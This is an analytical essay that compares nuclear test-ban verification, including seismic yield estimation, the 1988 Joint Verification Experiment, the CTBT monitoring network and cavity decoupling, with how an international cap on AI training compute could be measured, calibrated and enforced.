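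Training caps do not count any of this compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European Union's AI Act, a revoked US executive order and British plans, and finds that none of them attaches an obligation to inference. MIRI's draft also excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged.

A chip cap does limit inference, but mostly by limiting how widely people can use it. Chips that could run a million ordinary copies of a model could run only 100 copies that each use 10,000 times the compute. The cap would therefore rule out giving every customer answers that take this much compute. It would not stop a government or company from running a few such copies on a problem it cared about, which may be the more dangerous use.

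Inference has no good nuclear parallel. A state cannot push a warhead beyond its designed yield by using more resources when it detonates it, so treaties that limited explosions and weapons did not have to deal with finished weapons that could become more powerful in use.

### Whether to count inference

Ord thinks that fixing the training cap by adding inference to it would change the kind of rule it is. Training thresholds identify dangerous models, and regulators can classify a model once, when its training ends. If inference counted, the same model would be allowed for one task and forbidden for another. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, find that states have generally complied better in wartime with complete bans on a weapon than with rules that allow some uses. Their examples of these weaker partial rules include the early rules on submarines and aerial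 bombing. Their cases are about combat rather than computing, but they support Ord's preference for a simple boundary.

Ord also suggests that a lower training threshold could apply to models that developers have post-trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. Regulators would still classify models rather than uses, but they would have to decide which kinds of post-training counted. He acknowledges that this would make the rule more complicated and less clear.

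Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by trying to stop training before any model is dangerous enough for its inference to need control. If such a model already existed, they write, governments would also have to restrict inference, using more invasive measures. This helps explain the low cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which leaves some margin for gains from inference. But under Ord's rule, a tenfold margin in training compute disappears once a developer can make good use of about 27 times as much inference.

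Controls on inference would be hard to enforce against a government. Ansari rates twenty possible mechanisms and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude more on users' privacy than monitoring a training run. Inference is easier to spread across many sites than training, as Ord points out, so inspectors could not rely on finding a few very large data centres.

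### Small experiments and scaling laws

Scaling laws look rather like stockpile stewardship. Under a training cap, developers could still fit a curve to the results of small runs and use it to estimate the loss of a larger, forbidden run. Weapons laboratories similarly combine old test data with permitted experiments to judge how a warhead would perform in a banned nuclear test.

But stewardship mostly concerns warheads close to designs that the laboratories have tested, whereas a scaling law has to extend beyond the runs used to fit it to predict a forbidden run. The scaling law also predicts loss, and abilities are harder to predict, as Scher and colleagues concede. A developer might therefore forecast the loss accurately and still not know whether the model could, for example, design a pathogen.

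A more basic difference is that stewardship could replace nuclear tests because the warheads already existed, and good predictions let a state keep relying on them. Scaling laws cannot replace a forbidden training run in this way, because even a developer with a good prediction about a larger model must train it to get its weights.

Small runs could still help a developer prepare to break out of the agreement. The Arms Control Association estimates that the United States would need at least 18 months to prepare a demonstration explosion underground, and up to 36 months or more for a larger test that produced useful data. A developer that had refined its plans on small runs and already owned the chips could probably start a banned run much sooner. How long that run took would depend on the chip cap. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 292 days on 10,000 H100s and eight years on 1,000.

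## Measuring the size of a limited event

A limit such as 150 kilotons or 10²⁴ FLOP only works if the parties can measure the size of the event. Soviet nuclear tests were hard to measure because they took place deep underground in closed military areas, so the United States estimated their size from vibrations that had crossed thousands of kilometres of rock. It overestimated them for years, and in the 1980s it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the 1974 treaty's limit when the Soviet Union was probably complying.

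### From seismic waves to kilotons

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Some of the energy travels through the Earth as P waves, which compress and stretch the rock, and some travels along the surface as Rayleigh waves. Seismologists record the waves at many stations, correct each reading for distance and average the results. They express the average as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale, so a wave ten times as large has a magnitude one unit higher.

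To convert a P-wave magnitude into a yield, seismologists take explosions of known yield and fit a line to them:

**magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)**

The constant *a* is the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, and *b* is the rate at which magnitude rises with yield. Both depend on the rock. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give published curves for the American test site in Nevada and the main Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan:

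- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)
- Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

The difference comes from the rock beneath each site. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, the deep rock under Nevada is unusually hot and may be partly molten, so it absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so it transmits them strongly.

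If the Soviet Union had set off a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons, the largest the treaty allowed, the magnitude would have been 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(150), or about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada curve would have solved 6.08 = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield) and gotten about 470 kilotons, three times the true yield. Another Nevada curve, quoted in the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997), gives about 370 kilotons, so with either curve a legal test would have appeared to be far above the limit.

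### The charge of Soviet cheating

American seismologists found this bias in the early 1970s. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, write that the US government rejected the finding until 1977 and then adopted a correction that was too small. The government subtracted 0.2 from the magnitude of Soviet tests, although evidence available at the time pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk. Evernden had helped discover the bias, so he was a party to this dispute.

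The correction makes a large difference because an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third. The next table applies several corrections to the 150-kiloton test in the example, using the two curves from Khalturin and colleagues.

| Subtracted from the Soviet magnitude | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 470 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 260 kilotons |
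| 0.35 | 170 kilotons |
| 0.40 | 150 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 130 kilotons |

Analysts in the early 1980s could not have produced this table, because the Semipalatinsk curve summarises work that seismologists finished later. They could still have found evidence of a problem in the surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet explosions, Evernden and Marsh found that P waves, read on the Nevada curve, gave yields three to four times as large as surface waves did.

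In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. People who believed the Soviet Union was cheating claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University studied the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 and concluded that all were close to 150 kilotons.

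The accusers also had an argument that did not depend on absolute yields. The largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became noticeably bigger about two years after the two countries signed the treaty. If the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit at first, it must have exceeded the limit later. But the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that nobody knew whether the early tests had been at the limit. A similar rise had occurred before the treaty, and the Soviet Union may have moved its larger tests to Semipalatinsk from its Arctic site at Novaya Zemlya.

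The Office's review found little support for the charge. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method, but the same method put about as many American tests over the limit. Sykes and his colleagues put the average of the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk from 1976 to 1986 at about 150 kilotons. Their highest estimate for one explosion was 176 kilotons from P waves alone, which fell to 161 when they added surface waves. Statistical studies, including one by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, found a pattern consistent with the limit.

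This evidence cannot show that every test stayed under the limit. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of about 155 to 195 kilotons for five large explosions, though they thought small errors in the curves could explain the excess. Russia released information about Soviet yields in the early 1990s, and a later magnitude curve fits it remarkably well, according to *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020). That fit supports the seismologists' method, although the yields are the tester's own figures.

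### Errors a cheater can and cannot use

Any measurement has random error, which varies from one test to the next, and may have systematic error, which shifts every result in the same direction. The geological bias was systematic. Seismologists describe the total error with an uncertainty factor. If the factor is 2, the true yield lies between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

A state cannot rely on a factor-of-2 uncertainty to hide tests of up to 300 kilotons, because it cannot predict which way a random error will fall. Suppose it tests at 225 kilotons and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. One test would look smaller than the 150-kiloton limit about one time in eight, but five such tests would all look smaller only about once in 30,000 times. Inspectors therefore learn more from the whole series than from the test that looks largest. Judging the whole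 series also protects a state that complies, because about half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons will appear to be slightly over the limit.

Combining independent methods reduces random error. Three methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 give a combined factor of about 1.5, because their errors partly cancel. Combining methods cannot remove a systematic error that they share. Correcting that error requires calibrating the site, which means measuring an explosion there by a separate method and comparing the result with the seismic estimate.

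Under the treaty's original protocol, the two sides would exchange calibration data only after ratification. Each would give the other geological data and the yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area. The US Senate held back its approval partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, which delayed the exchange of data meant to improve those measurements. Many experts also questioned the value of calibration yields that the other side could not check.

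### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1987 both governments sent weapons scientists to Geneva to help the diplomats with this problem. They agreed on the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each country would explode a nuclear device at its own test site while both measured the yield. The foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

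The Reagan administration wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, which measures the explosion's shock wave from a few metres away:

1. Workers drill a hole parallel to the one that holds the bomb, about ten metres away for a test near 150 kilotons. They lower an electrical cable down it to below the depth of the bomb.
2. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable and short-circuits it. As the wave expands, it destroys more of the cable.
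3. Equipment on the surface repeatedly measures how much intact cable remains, which shows how fast the shock wave is growing.
4. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can calculate the yield from the speed and the properties of the nearby rock.

The signal never passes through the deep rock, so the bias between Nevada and Semipalatinsk does not affect it. However, the method requires close access. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalled in an interview for the Nuclear Museum that supporters of the method called it "semi-intrusive" because it put a foreign cable beside a live nuclear device. An irregularly shaped bomb canister can also distort the result unless the two sides agree on rules for it.

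Shortly before the experiment, the Office of Technology Assessment compared the accuracy of the available methods. The ranges in the last column follow from its figures.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | Likely range for an estimate of 150 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic, as the US government described it | 2 | 75–300 |
| Seismic, best methods without calibration | 1.5–1.6 | 94–240 at worst |
| Seismic, at a calibrated site | 1.3 | 115–195 |
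| CORRTEX, above 50 kilotons | 1.3 | 115–195 |
| Radiochemical analysis of the debris | 1.1 | 136–165 |

CORRTEX was therefore no more accurate than seismic measurement at a calibrated site. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the two countries could use it for a few calibration explosions and then stop.

The American explosion, code-named Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. Seven Soviet nuclear scientists watched from a control room thirty miles away, where Hecker worried that the bomb might fizzle in front of them, according to Discover's *Testing Nuclear Weapons Is More Important Than Ever*. The test cost $25 million. A site manager said its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

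The Soviet explosion followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. American military transport planes had flown the equipment across the Soviet Union, and the Soviet hosts let the Americans use their own rig to drill the cable hole. Each team used its own instruments at both sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, so neither had to trust the other's readings.

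The Soviet explosion was also a test of seismology. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, estimated its yield at 113 kilotons from surface and body waves. They used calibration curves made before the explosion, so they could not have adjusted the curves to fit it. A 113-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would look like one of about 360 kilotons on the uncorrected Nevada curve from the earlier example.

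The United States now had its own close-range measurement of a Soviet explosion, which it could use to check its estimates of past and future tests. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued that a government guilty of cheating would never have offered such a check. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the leaders who made the offer had not ordered the tests of the late 1970s. One explosion also calibrates estimates only for the part of a test site where the rock is similar.

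The Soviet participants remembered the contact between scientists more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet participant, thought it was the trust the teams had built step by step.

### The 1990 protocol

The experiment led to a new verification protocol for the threshold treaty, which both countries ratified in 1990. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) lists the protocol's main provisions. The other side may measure any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, using seismic instruments and a close-range method such as CORRTEX. Inspectors may visit for tests planned above 35 kilotons. Each side also reports the boundaries and geology of its testing areas.

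Measurement begins at a third of the legal limit, which leaves room for a bomb to turn out larger than its designers planned. MIRI's draft for AI leaves much more room, because monitoring begins at 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of its cap. In both cases, the trigger depends on the party's stated plans.

The protocol also defines a single test. According to the text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, two or more explosions count as one test if they occur within a circle two kilometres wide and within a tenth of a second. Without this rule, a state could have set off several bombs together and applied the limit to each.

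These rules were little used. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, before the treaty entered into force, and the United States stopped testing in September 1992. The experiment is good evidence that rivals can agree on how to measure an event, but there is much less evidence about how well the system would have worked over years of routine testing.

### Two ways to measure a training run

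Inspectors with access to a developer's records can calculate the size of a training run in two ways. One starts from the model:

**total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to produce the model's output, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights. The total is about six operations per parameter for each token, leaving out some smaller computations that grow with the length of the text.

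The other method starts from the hardware and multiplies the chip-hours, converted to seconds, by each chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed achieved.

DeepSeek published enough about its DeepSeek-V3 model to try both. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and used about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips but the same top speed. The calculation from the model gives

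6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For the hardware, 2.8 million chip-hours is about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At 40 per cent of the top 16-bit speed, the total is

(1.0 × 10¹⁰) × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The results differ by about a fifth, which is less than seismologists expected two estimates of the same explosion to differ. They would match if the chips had run at 33 per cent of top speed. A few per cent of the chip-hours also went to later stages of training, which are not included in the token count.

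But the agreement depends on choosing the right inputs.

| Calculation for DeepSeek-V3 | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 6 × all parameters × tokens | 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours at 30 per cent of 16-bit speed | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours at 50 per cent of 16-bit speed | 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Chip-hours at 40 per cent of 8-bit speed | 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

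Counting all the parameters overstates the run's size by a factor of 18, a much larger error than estimating a Soviet test's yield from the Nevada curve. The last row is also misleading. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the run reached only about 17 per cent of that higher speed.

The fraction of top speed resembles the constant *a* in the seismic formula. It depends on the site, outsiders cannot easily see it, and a wrong value shifts every estimate for that site by the same factor. In this case, both calculations put the training above MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the chips would have had to run below 10 per cent of their 16-bit speed for it to fit. If the cap were 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one calculation would put the training above it and the other below.

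Hardware records can also prove that a run stayed under the cap, because a chip's top speed limits how much computation it can do in a given time. A cluster of 100 H100s can perform at most 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP in 100 days of 16-bit work, so it could not have broken the cap. In 8-bit work the maximum doubles to 1.7 × 10²⁴, which is above the cap, so the same records would not prove compliance.

These calculations depend on accurate records. Outsiders can measure the seismic waves from a nuclear test without the tester's cooperation, but they can learn parameter and token counts only if someone reports them. Chip-hours are easier to check because inspectors can count the chips and observe how long they run.

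### What the total should include

Scher and colleagues express MIRI's cap as total training FLOP. Anyone applying such a cap has to decide which operations to count, and that choice can determine whether a run is legal.

**Number format.** Regulators could count every operation equally or give less weight to operations on numbers with fewer bits. If an 8-bit operation counted as half a 16-bit one, DeepSeek-V3's total would fall to about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If developers could train equally well with 4-bit numbers, and each operation counted as a quarter, the total would be about 0.8 × 10²⁴ and the run would comply. Equal counting is stricter and simpler, and it gives developers no reason to change formats just to reduce their total.

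**Reinforcement learning** trains a model on its own scored attempts at a task. Generating the attempts is inference, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 37 billion active parameters writes a trillion tokens of attempts and then trains on 300 billion of them. The training takes 6.7 × 10²² FLOP and the attempts take 7.4 × 10²². The training alone is below MIRI's limit of 10²³ for further training of an existing model, but the two together exceed it. It makes sense to count both, since the training could not happen without the attempts.

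Developers also train models on synthetic data, such as text that other models wrote. Generating five trillion tokens with the same 37-billion-parameter model takes 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while training an 8-billion-parameter model on them takes only 2.4 × 10²³. Counting only the training would therefore miss more than half the compute. But if ten developers used the same text, adding all the compute used to generate it to each developer's total would count it ten times. Regulators would have to choose between this overcounting and leaving the compute used to generate the data out of each new model's total.

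**Several runs feeding one model.** A developer might train a model with 6 × 10²³ FLOP, stop for a month, and continue from the saved weights with another 6 × 10²³. Each run is below the cap, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is above it. The nuclear definition would treat the runs as separate events because they are far apart in time. That works for explosions, since a bomb detonated in June adds nothing to the force of one detonated in July. But training accumulates in the weights, so a cap needs to apply to the combined compute of every run that contributed to the model, wherever and whenever each took place.

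None of these choices addresses the separate problem that better methods let developers get more capability from the same FLOP.

### A joint calibration exercise for AI

An AI version of the Joint Verification Experiment could begin with a training run of agreed size in each country. Visiting inspectors would estimate each run's FLOP with their own equipment, then compare their estimate with the true total. The two sides would know this total more accurately than in the nuclear case, because they could agree on a program and count almost exactly how many operations it requires.

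The exercise should vary whatever might fool the inspectors, such as the type of chip, the number format and the fraction of top speed. It should also mix training with inference, because monitoring under the MIRI draft starts with finding out which of the two a group of chips is doing, and reinforcement learning combines them. Some runs should keep the weights, data and training methods hidden from the inspectors, as they would be in real inspections. Rivals would have little use for a measurement that worked only when the developer revealed everything.

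The runs would cost little. At 40 per cent of top speed, a run of 10²² FLOP takes about 7,000 H100-hours, or $14,000 if an hour costs $2. A run at the 10²⁴ cap would cost about $1.4 million, far less than Kearsarge cost. The two countries could therefore afford dozens of runs instead of one each, enough to separate random errors from systematic ones. Unlike the rock under Semipalatinsk, chips and software change, so the countries would have to repeat the exercise.

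As of October 2026, no two governments appear to have tried such an exercise. The nuclear experiment came 14 years after the signing of the treaty it was meant to rescue. Calibrating before signing an AI treaty would let negotiators choose a cap and a margin of error that their inspectors could measure.

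## Finding an event that nobody declared

A government that broke a test ban or a training cap would not hand over its records, so other governments would first have to discover that the test or training run had happened. They have a worldwide network of sensors for detecting nuclear explosions, but no such network exists for training runs, and it is not clear what its sensors would measure.

### The monitoring network

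The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty provides for an International Monitoring System of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. By the end of 2025, the test-ban organisation in Vienna had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories as meeting its technical requirements, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A station in Antarctica was certified on 5 October 2026, according to Alaska Native News' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system*. If nothing else has changed, 308 of the 337 planned facilities are now certified.

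| Type of station | What it detects | Planned | Certified, end of 2025 | Share of data delivered, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | Waves in the ground | 50 | 45 | 88% |
| Auxiliary seismic | Waves in the ground, as a supplement | 120 | 110 | 84% |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound in the oceans | 11 | 11 | 85% |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 | 54 | 98% |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles and, at half the stations, gases | 80 | 73 | 96% for particles, 87% for gases |

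The last column uses figures from the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Certified stations still break down, and some are very remote. The organisation's budgets since 1997 add up to about $3.1 billion, roughly four-fifths of it for verification. Governments have paid for this even though the treaty has never entered into force.

### Locating an event

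An underground explosion sends out P waves, described in the previous section, and slower S waves, which shake the rock from side to side. In the rock just below the Earth's crust, P waves travel at about 8 kilometres per second and S waves at about 4.5. The delay between the two therefore grows with distance:

**distance = delay × (P speed × S speed) ÷ (P speed − S speed)**

At these speeds, each second of delay adds about 10 kilometres to the distance, so a delay of 60 seconds means the source is about 600 kilometres away. The delay at each station places the event somewhere on a circle around that station, and the circles from three stations meet at a point. In practice, a computer searches for the position, depth and starting time that best fit the arrival times at every station. Those are four unknowns (position counts as two), so the calculation needs at least four arrival times, and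 extra ones reduce the error.

Many primary stations are arrays, groups of sensors spread over several kilometres. The Warramunga station in Australia has 24 seismometers and eight infrasound sensors spread over 20 kilometres, according to Dnevnik.hr's *Australski stručnjak upozorava svijet*. A wave reaches some sensors slightly before others, which shows the direction it came from. Analysts can also line up the 24 seismometer recordings and add them together, which partly cancels random noise and makes the signal stand out about five times more clearly than on one instrument. Warramunga clearly recorded North Korea's largest test, in 2017, from about 7,000 kilometres away.

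The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which locates events and publishes them in a bulletin. The treaty leaves member states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, as the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains. States may add evidence from their own satellites and sensors, known as national technical means. The Council judged American national technical means superior to the international network, but much of what they collect is secret, so the United States cannot always show it to others. The international network's advantage is that every member can examine its data.

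### Telling explosions from earthquakes

An explosion pushes outward in all directions from a small space within a fraction of a second. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a fault, usually over a larger area and for longer. As a result, an explosion puts relatively more energy into P waves and less into the long, slow waves that travel along the surface.

Seismologists use this difference by calculating both a body-wave magnitude from an event's P waves and a surface-wave magnitude from its Rayleigh waves. If an explosion and an earthquake have the same body-wave magnitude, the explosion's surface-wave magnitude is typically lower by about one unit or more, which means its surface waves are about a tenth as large or smaller. Depth also helps distinguish the two, since many earthquakes begin far deeper than anyone can drill.

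Small events may not produce surface waves strong enough for distant stations to measure. Analysts then compare P waves with S waves at closer stations, or compare the whole recording with older ones from the same area. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, did this for a magnitude 4.8 event close to the Chinese test site. Its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than like those of past nuclear tests.

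Radioactive gases can show that an explosion was nuclear. Seismic waves cannot, because a large chemical explosion produces similar ones. Splitting uranium or plutonium produces several forms of xenon, a gas that hardly reacts with anything and so can seep through cracks that hold back solid particles. The most useful forms decay within days or weeks, so finding them points to a recent release. Analysts can then use weather models to work out where the air came from. But nuclear reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release xenon, so finding it is strong evidence only when it fits a seismic event. Finding none proves little, because a tester may manage to seal the gas underground. Gas detection is also the least complete part of the network, with 26 certified systems out of a planned 40.

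### The smallest test the network can find

Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, put the network's current threshold at about 500 tonnes of TNT in a statement published by CTBTO (2026). That is one three-hundredth of the limit in the 1974 threshold treaty, so a test large enough to break that treaty would be very hard to miss. But the comprehensive ban covers explosions of any size, so a state could break it with one too small for the network to identify.

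The threshold is lower in some places. The National Research Council calculated that the network could detect an ordinary 15-tonne explosion at Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic, because seismic waves travel well through the rock there and sensitive stations are within range.

The network detected all six tests that North Korea declared between 2006 and 2017, according to CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*. As Baker noted, we can infer little from that record about how well the network would detect a hidden test.

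### Muffled explosions

The classic doubt about test bans is that a state could hide an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary test, the bomb melts and crushes the surrounding rock, which sends out strong seismic waves. In a big enough cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside, and the walls flex without breaking. Specialists call this decoupling, and the decoupling factor is how many times weaker it makes the seismic signal.

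Two tests supply most of the evidence, both in salt. The National Research Council describes them in detail:

- **Sterling**, 1966. The United States exploded a 0.38-kiloton device in Mississippi, in a cavity left by an earlier test of 5.3 kilotons. The signal was about 70 times weaker than normal.
- **Azgir**, 1976. The Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity 74 metres wide, left by a 64-kiloton test. The signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

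The claim that a 70-kiloton test could look like a 1-kiloton test came from Sterling. The Council called this wrong because nobody could fully decouple 70 kilotons, and the network would confidently detect a 1-kiloton signal anyway. Azgir showed that decoupling weakens quickly when a bomb is too large for its cavity. Computer models adjusted to match Sterling predicted that the Azgir cavity would reduce the signal by a factor of 50 to 65, around four times the factor seismologists observed.

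To fully decouple a 5-kiloton explosion in salt, a state would need a spherical cavity about 73 metres across and 900 metres underground. It would have to dig out about 200,000 cubic metres without attracting attention. It would also need to contain the radioactive gas and know the bomb's yield fairly well before testing it, because an unexpectedly large explosion would overload the cavity. Old test cavities don't help much. All eight Soviet cavities large enough to fully decouple a kiloton are in Kazakhstan or Uzbekistan, where other states would pay close attention to any tremor.

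The Council concluded that hidden tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were not credible for the countries that worried the United States. A fully decoupled one-kiloton test would still look like an ordinary explosion of about 15 tonnes, which is detectable in regions with good coverage. *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) shows that the report did not persuade every defence expert. The evidence is also thin, since Sterling, a small test in 1966, is the only nearly full decoupling on record. That is a problem for a cheater too, who would have to rely on the same test.

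### The disputed event of 22 June 2020

Doubt is harder to dismiss for tests below a kiloton. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior US State Department official, accused China of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and of using decoupling to hide its testing. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that another official put the magnitude at 2.75 and that DiNanno alleged Chinese preparations for tests with yields of hundreds of tons. China called the charge groundless.

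The network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Floyd said both were far below the 500-tonne level and that these data alone could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors for nuclear tests, found P waves that were strong compared with the S waves, as in an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and natural earthquakes can look the same under those conditions. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told NPR (2026) that nobody could really confirm or deny a test.

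A rough calculation shows why. On the Semipalatinsk curve from the previous section, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to an ordinary explosion of about 5 tonnes, although seismologists fitted that curve to much larger tests. China's past tests at the site were in granite and other rock, for which Liang gives a decoupling factor of 20 to 40, so the same signal could come from a muffled explosion of 100 to 200 tonnes. A small earthquake could also produce a signal of that magnitude.

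Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, sets out three possibilities: a test below the network's threshold, a test that the data centre missed, or no test. The treaty would allow an inspection of the area, but only after it enters into force.

### What detection let governments ban

Governments have tended to ban the tests they could detect. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as an opening for spies. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections.

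Daley argues that three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept, rather than scientific findings, and that opponents of a ban later made a similar judgement about decoupling. They assumed the best conditions for a cheater and treated any remaining chance of success as a reason to reject the treaty. Opponents of a compute cap would make the same argument, since they can always describe a run that inspectors might miss.

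When governments negotiated the comprehensive ban in the 1990s, they already had a tested design for a monitoring network. It came largely from the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that began work in Geneva in 1976. For two decades its members developed common methods for recording, exchanging and analysing seismic data. They ran large international trials in 1984 and 1991, and began another in 1995. They kept working through years when governments had no prospect of agreeing on a ban, and much of their work went into the treaty's verification system.

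Daley takes this as evidence that joint technical testing can come before a political agreement. He recommends something similar for AI, starting with national or unofficial exercises. He also considers the precedent limited, because the group worked within established arms control institutions and took twenty years. The chips and training methods that an AI group studied would be obsolete long before twenty years had passed.

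### What a training run gives away

Unlike a nuclear test, which produces seismic waves that seismologists could study, a training run produces no natural signal that travels far beyond the building. A large data centre does need a heavy power supply, and because chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, it also needs a lot of cooling equipment. Both are visible from outside. But the chips need much the same power and cooling when they answer customers' questions, so an outside observer can see that a building is full of computers but not what they are computing.

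Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how small a data centre must be to blend in with ordinary buildings. At about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100-equivalents, a centre needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. The building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers are rare on American commercial buildings less than about nine times that size. A small building with big cooling towers is therefore suspicious. At about 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hotel or supermarket. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

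The next table compares these sizes with the training caps proposed for AI. The times assume that every chip runs at 40 per cent of top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 292 days | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unlikely | 29 days | 292 days | 80 years |
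| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually, if nobody hides it | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes, if nobody hides it | 7 hours | 3 days | 292 days |

Satellites are therefore useful for enforcing the highest caps but nearly useless for the lowest. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year needs a data centre far larger than the smallest that satellites can detect. A container-sized facility could reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than ten months. MIRI's draft would require states to declare any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which is about 1/600 of the smallest size that satellites can detect.

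The 10-megawatt figure rests on little evidence. It comes mainly from a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records would give investigators a list of buildings to check, but would not be enough to identify the data centres among them, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw high, steady power. Investigators would also need the electricity company's cooperation to get the list.

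### Why hidden chips are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute agreement into three tasks. Inspectors must prevent forbidden work on the chips they monitor, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. The difficulty of each task depends on how many chips a violation requires.

They expect the first two tasks to remain feasible, though more expensive, as the threshold falls. Inspectors can monitor each chip in a declared building at any threshold, and can switch the building off as a last resort. New chips come from a handful of factories, so a record can begin there.

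In their view, hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites. A smaller site has less cooling equipment, fewer employees who might talk and fewer records, and the number of similar buildings rises into the millions. They conclude that this task will fail first, with detection dropping sharply below 10,000 H100-equivalents.

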